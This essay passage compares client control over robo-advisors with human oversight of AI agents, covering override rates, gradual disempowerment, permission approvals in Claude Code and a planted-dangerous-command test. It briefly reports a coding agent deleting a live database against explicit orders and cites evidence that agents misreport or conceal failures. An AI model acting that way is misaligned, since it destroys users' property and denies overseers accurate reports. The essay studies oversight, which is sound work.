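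Tracking explains well how a client can have control without overriding anything. A client has control in this sense if the portfolio would change when their reasons did. Someone whose service gradually moves into bonds as retirement approaches, as planned, may have more of this control than someone who changes profile every week in response to the news. But if a client loses their job and the algorithm keeps 60% in stocks because nobody has updated the client's details, tracking has failed, and the client needs an override to fix it.

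This suggests a better measure than the override rate. A firm could identify clients who lost a job or retired early in a given year and count how many changed or confirmed their allocation within three months. Clients who did neither may have lost control of their portfolios in the sense that matters here, even if their returns were excellent.

The tracing condition is less useful for this purpose because a portfolio manager at the firm could satisfy it while the client has no influence at all. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find someone responsible for a mistake, a central concern in the weapons debate, but a client wants to be able to change what happens to the money.

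Tracking also leaves open which of a person's reasons the system should respond to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow someone's immediate reasons perfectly while failing their more distant ones. Suppose a frightened client retakes the questionnaire in a crash, gives gloomier answers, and the algorithm sells half the stocks. The sale follows the client's current feelings but may work against their wish to retire comfortably in 20 years.

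The paper also discusses the view that the system should track the reasons people ought to act on, not just the reasons they do act on. This has obvious appeal for weapons, but it would let a firm managing savings decide which of the client's wishes count, much like the algorithm in Capponi and colleagues' model that holds more stocks than a cautious client wants. A delay or an explanation seems a better way to deal with panic, because the client still makes the decision.

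Investors who don't use their right to override might also become less able to use it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when it fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on someone's behalf, and argue that long use wears down the attention and critical thinking people need to supervise them.

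Robo-advisor clients only partly fit this picture. Both the French savers and Vanguard's clients logged in more often after signing up, so their attention didn't fade right away. Many also had little investing skill to lose. But Vanguard's clients mostly logged in for a quick look at their balances, and someone could do that every day for years without learning whether holding 60% in stocks still suits them.

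*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides some direct evidence that activity isn't the same as control. Its 36 participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the problem as on tasks where people tended to catch it. The study is small, and it concerns errors with a right answer, unlike most choices about risk. Still, a client who often overrides a robo-advisor may similarly adjust the share of stocks while overlooking the fees.

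### What clustering in crashes means

A cluster of overrides in a crash may be a sign that clients have kept control. Studying a portfolio takes time and in most months brings a client little benefit, so it is reasonable to ignore it until something important happens, such as a crash. If withdrawals had stayed flat while stocks lost a third of their value, we might wonder whether clients could get their money out at all. Withdrawals at Yomoni doubled in March 2020, which suggests that the controls worked when more people than usual wanted to use them.

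That argument shows only that clients could act. Retained control also involves judgement, and fear can make people act without much of it. Some clients may also have withdrawn money to cover living costs, not because of any view about the algorithm.

A third possibility is that clients left because the service gave them no way to make a smaller change. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by trying to change it from within, which he called voice. Withdrawing money from a robo-advisor is exit. Voice includes complaining, asking for a restriction, or telling the service that circumstances have changed. Choosing a safer profile is between the two, because the client stays but gives up part of the original plan.

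Suppose that in a crash 60 of a service's 1,000 clients want to skip one purchase of stocks and change nothing else. If the service has a pause button, all 60 use it and nobody leaves. Without the button, perhaps 45 do nothing, 10 switch to a safer profile and five withdraw their money. The service with the button gives clients more control, and its override rate is 6%, compared with 1.5% without the button. Someone who measured control by withdrawals alone would wrongly conclude that the service without the button gives clients more control.

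Robo-advisors differ in how much control clients retain. Betterment's clients can ask for a partial pause in rebalancing, while Yomoni's can't. Wealthfront suggested that clients who wanted frequent changes leave for another manager.

Users of AI agents have a similar problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 documented incidents and concluded that users need controls between handing over the whole task and doing it all themselves. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company founder's live database while he had forbidden any changes, and he found out only afterwards. Incident databases record failures but not successes, so they can't show how common such gaps in control are.

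A robo-advisor could search its own logs for signs that clients left because they couldn't make the change they wanted. A client who opens the profile page during a crash, looks through the options and closes the account the same afternoon probably wanted something the page didn't offer. It would also help to know whether clients who left had phoned first, and where they moved their money. Vanguard's exit interviews suggest that most clients will explain why they left if asked.

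The clustering of overrides in crashes seems like decent evidence that clients can change what happens to their money, but weak evidence that they judge it well. It is not evidence that they would notice a slow change in a calm market.

### Money under a standing mandate

That last gap matters more for AI agents that invest or spend under a standing mandate, such as "keep three months' expenses in cash, pay my bills and invest the rest". The person gives this instruction once, and the agent then decides on each transaction by itself.

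*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that many small delegations like this could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power. According to the paper, economies and governments broadly serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to keep them reasonably well off. If AI does most of the work, that dependence disappears, and people also have less bargaining power to steer these systems.

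In this account, competition drives the process, because a company that insists on careful human oversight is slower than one that doesn't and eventually loses to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which humans make a shrinking share of the decisions but might not notice, because they remain wealthy and the economy grows quickly.

Override rates would be a poor way to detect a loss of control, because people would rarely intervene either if their agents served them well or if they had lost track of what their agents were doing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring other things, including "the scale of unsupervised AI spending".

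Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, disputes the economic part of the argument. Even if wages disappear, he writes, people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Competition doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because an owner can stay competitive by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it. Davidson thinks the serious danger is either that the AI doesn't do what its owner wants or that a few people end up owning nearly everything. If the AI is trustworthy, handing decisions to it might increase people's effective control.

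On this reply, most people's economic influence would depend on retaining control over their invested money. Robo-advisors offer a small warning. Schwab's clients owned the money in their portfolios, but the firm profited from how much of it was held in cash. Davidson's argument depends on an AI that works for the client even when that costs the provider money, and legal ownership alone doesn't guarantee such an AI.

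He also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they leave out people who organise, resist or change their minds about a technology, as people often have in the past.

The extra overrides in a crash are a modest example of such feedback, since more people step in when something goes visibly wrong. However, relative disempowerment would have no equivalent of a 30% fall in a month, and account balances might be rising throughout. The complaints about Wealthfront's fund show that some clients object to a quiet change even without a crash, but at Schwab it took a regulator to object. These two cases don't settle whether people will notice in time, but they make it risky to assume that they will.

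### How often do people stop AI agents?

The best data on how people supervise agents concern programming rather than finance. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface, while finance made up at most a few per cent. One group of agents was trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

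More detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At the time it asked for permission before each action by default, though users could let it approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

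This looks like a move from an approval design to an automatic one. Experienced users stop checking every step and instead interrupt when something seems wrong. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

That is reasonable, but the rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. Experienced users may give the agent longer and harder tasks, and a 20-minute turn offers more chances to interrupt than a 45-second one. People also interrupt for different reasons. In 32% of cases they were adding missing technical information or correcting the agent, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% they had changed what they wanted. Claude classified these reasons, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited how far staff could check its classifications.

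Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. At least some of that fall plausibly happened because staff agreed with the agent more often, as there was less to correct.

Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests, along with test results that make a high approval rate look much less reassuring. To find out how closely people read the requests, researchers hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which was prevented from doing any harm. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

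The planted command separates inattention from agreement, which the ordinary approval rate can't do. The attention model applies here with one adjustment. A French saver who ignores an email has turned the trade down, but a programmer who ignores a request gets no work done, so clicking "yes" is the easy way to carry on. The refusal rate is therefore a × d, the share of requests users read times the share of those they object to, as in an automatic design. Nearly everyone who read the dangerous command should have refused it, so d is close to 1 and a is about 13.6%. If users normally pay that much attention, the 3% refusal rate implies that they would object to roughly 22% of ordinary requests if they read them all.

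The 22% is probably too high. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real users may be more careful. If half of real users read each request, the same 3% would imply that they disagree with only 6% of requests. A robo-advisor could run a similar test in a copy of its app that can't trade, by showing volunteers an absurd proposal, such as moving a cautious retiree entirely into stocks.

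Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with because they depend on what the user wants. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive requests too often may start approving them without checking them properly. The drop from 17% to 5% within a session fits that warning. The French savers received only about one alert a year, so too many requests can hardly have been their problem, and they more likely didn't look at all.

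Anthropic used these results to justify a new default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans had an automated check, rather than the user, review the agent's actions. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

This is close to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which a machine replaces human oversight because it does the job better and faster. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted work. But if people were approving more than 85% of clearly dangerous commands, they haven't given up much real control, and they can still switch back. They would lose more if they also stopped reviewing plans, where they seem to have been making real choices.

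### What carries over from robo-advisors

The effect of defaults almost certainly carries over to agents. Programmers who click "yes", French savers who ignore emails and Americans who stay in target-date funds mostly end up with whatever takes the least effort. So an agent's override rate, like a robo-advisor's, is hard to interpret until we know what happens when the user does nothing. The need for controls short of leaving also carries over, and is probably greater for an agent that manages bills, spending and investments together. If users can only switch the agent off, they may put up with a bad investment decision to avoid missing a rent payment.

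The finding that investors lose little by overriding a robo-advisor, or by failing to, does not carry over to AI agents. French savers lost less than 0.1 percentage points a year on average by deciding for themselves, but their robo-advisor chose from a short menu of funds and proposed small trades that they could reverse for free. It also followed a fixed rule, so a client who knew the target could work out the next purchase by hand. An agent under a standing mandate could pay a stranger, sign a contract or buy something it can't return. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible, but one large payment could matter more than thousands of file edits.

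Disagreement is also harder to define when an agent is told to "invest the rest sensibly." A robo-advisor has a target allocation, so both the client and the firm can measure drift from it. The agent's instruction sets no such target, so the user would have to judge whether each decision was sensible. That judgment would often rely on the agent's own account, which a simple rebalancing formula doesn't produce, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can misreport why they acted or conceal failures.

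This problem is worse with faster systems. Robo-advisors rebalance a few times a year, so clients have weeks to think. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person doesn't make that person effective, especially if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. An agent that makes 200 small purchases a day will either send its user too many requests to consider or act without asking.

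Another difference is that the robo-advisors in the main studies don't learn from approvals, so a client who accepts a trade without reading it affects only their own account. Developers often use human feedback to train AI models, and Mitchell and colleagues worry that careless approvals could train future agents to make poor decisions.

These differences complicate Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track unsupervised spending. If a purchase counts as supervised whenever someone clicks "approve", measured unsupervised spending could stay near zero while hardly anyone reads what they are approving. A more informative figure would weight approved spending by how often users catch a planted error. If users caught 13.6% of planted errors, as the testers did, $100 million of approved purchases would include only about $13.6 million that someone had checked.
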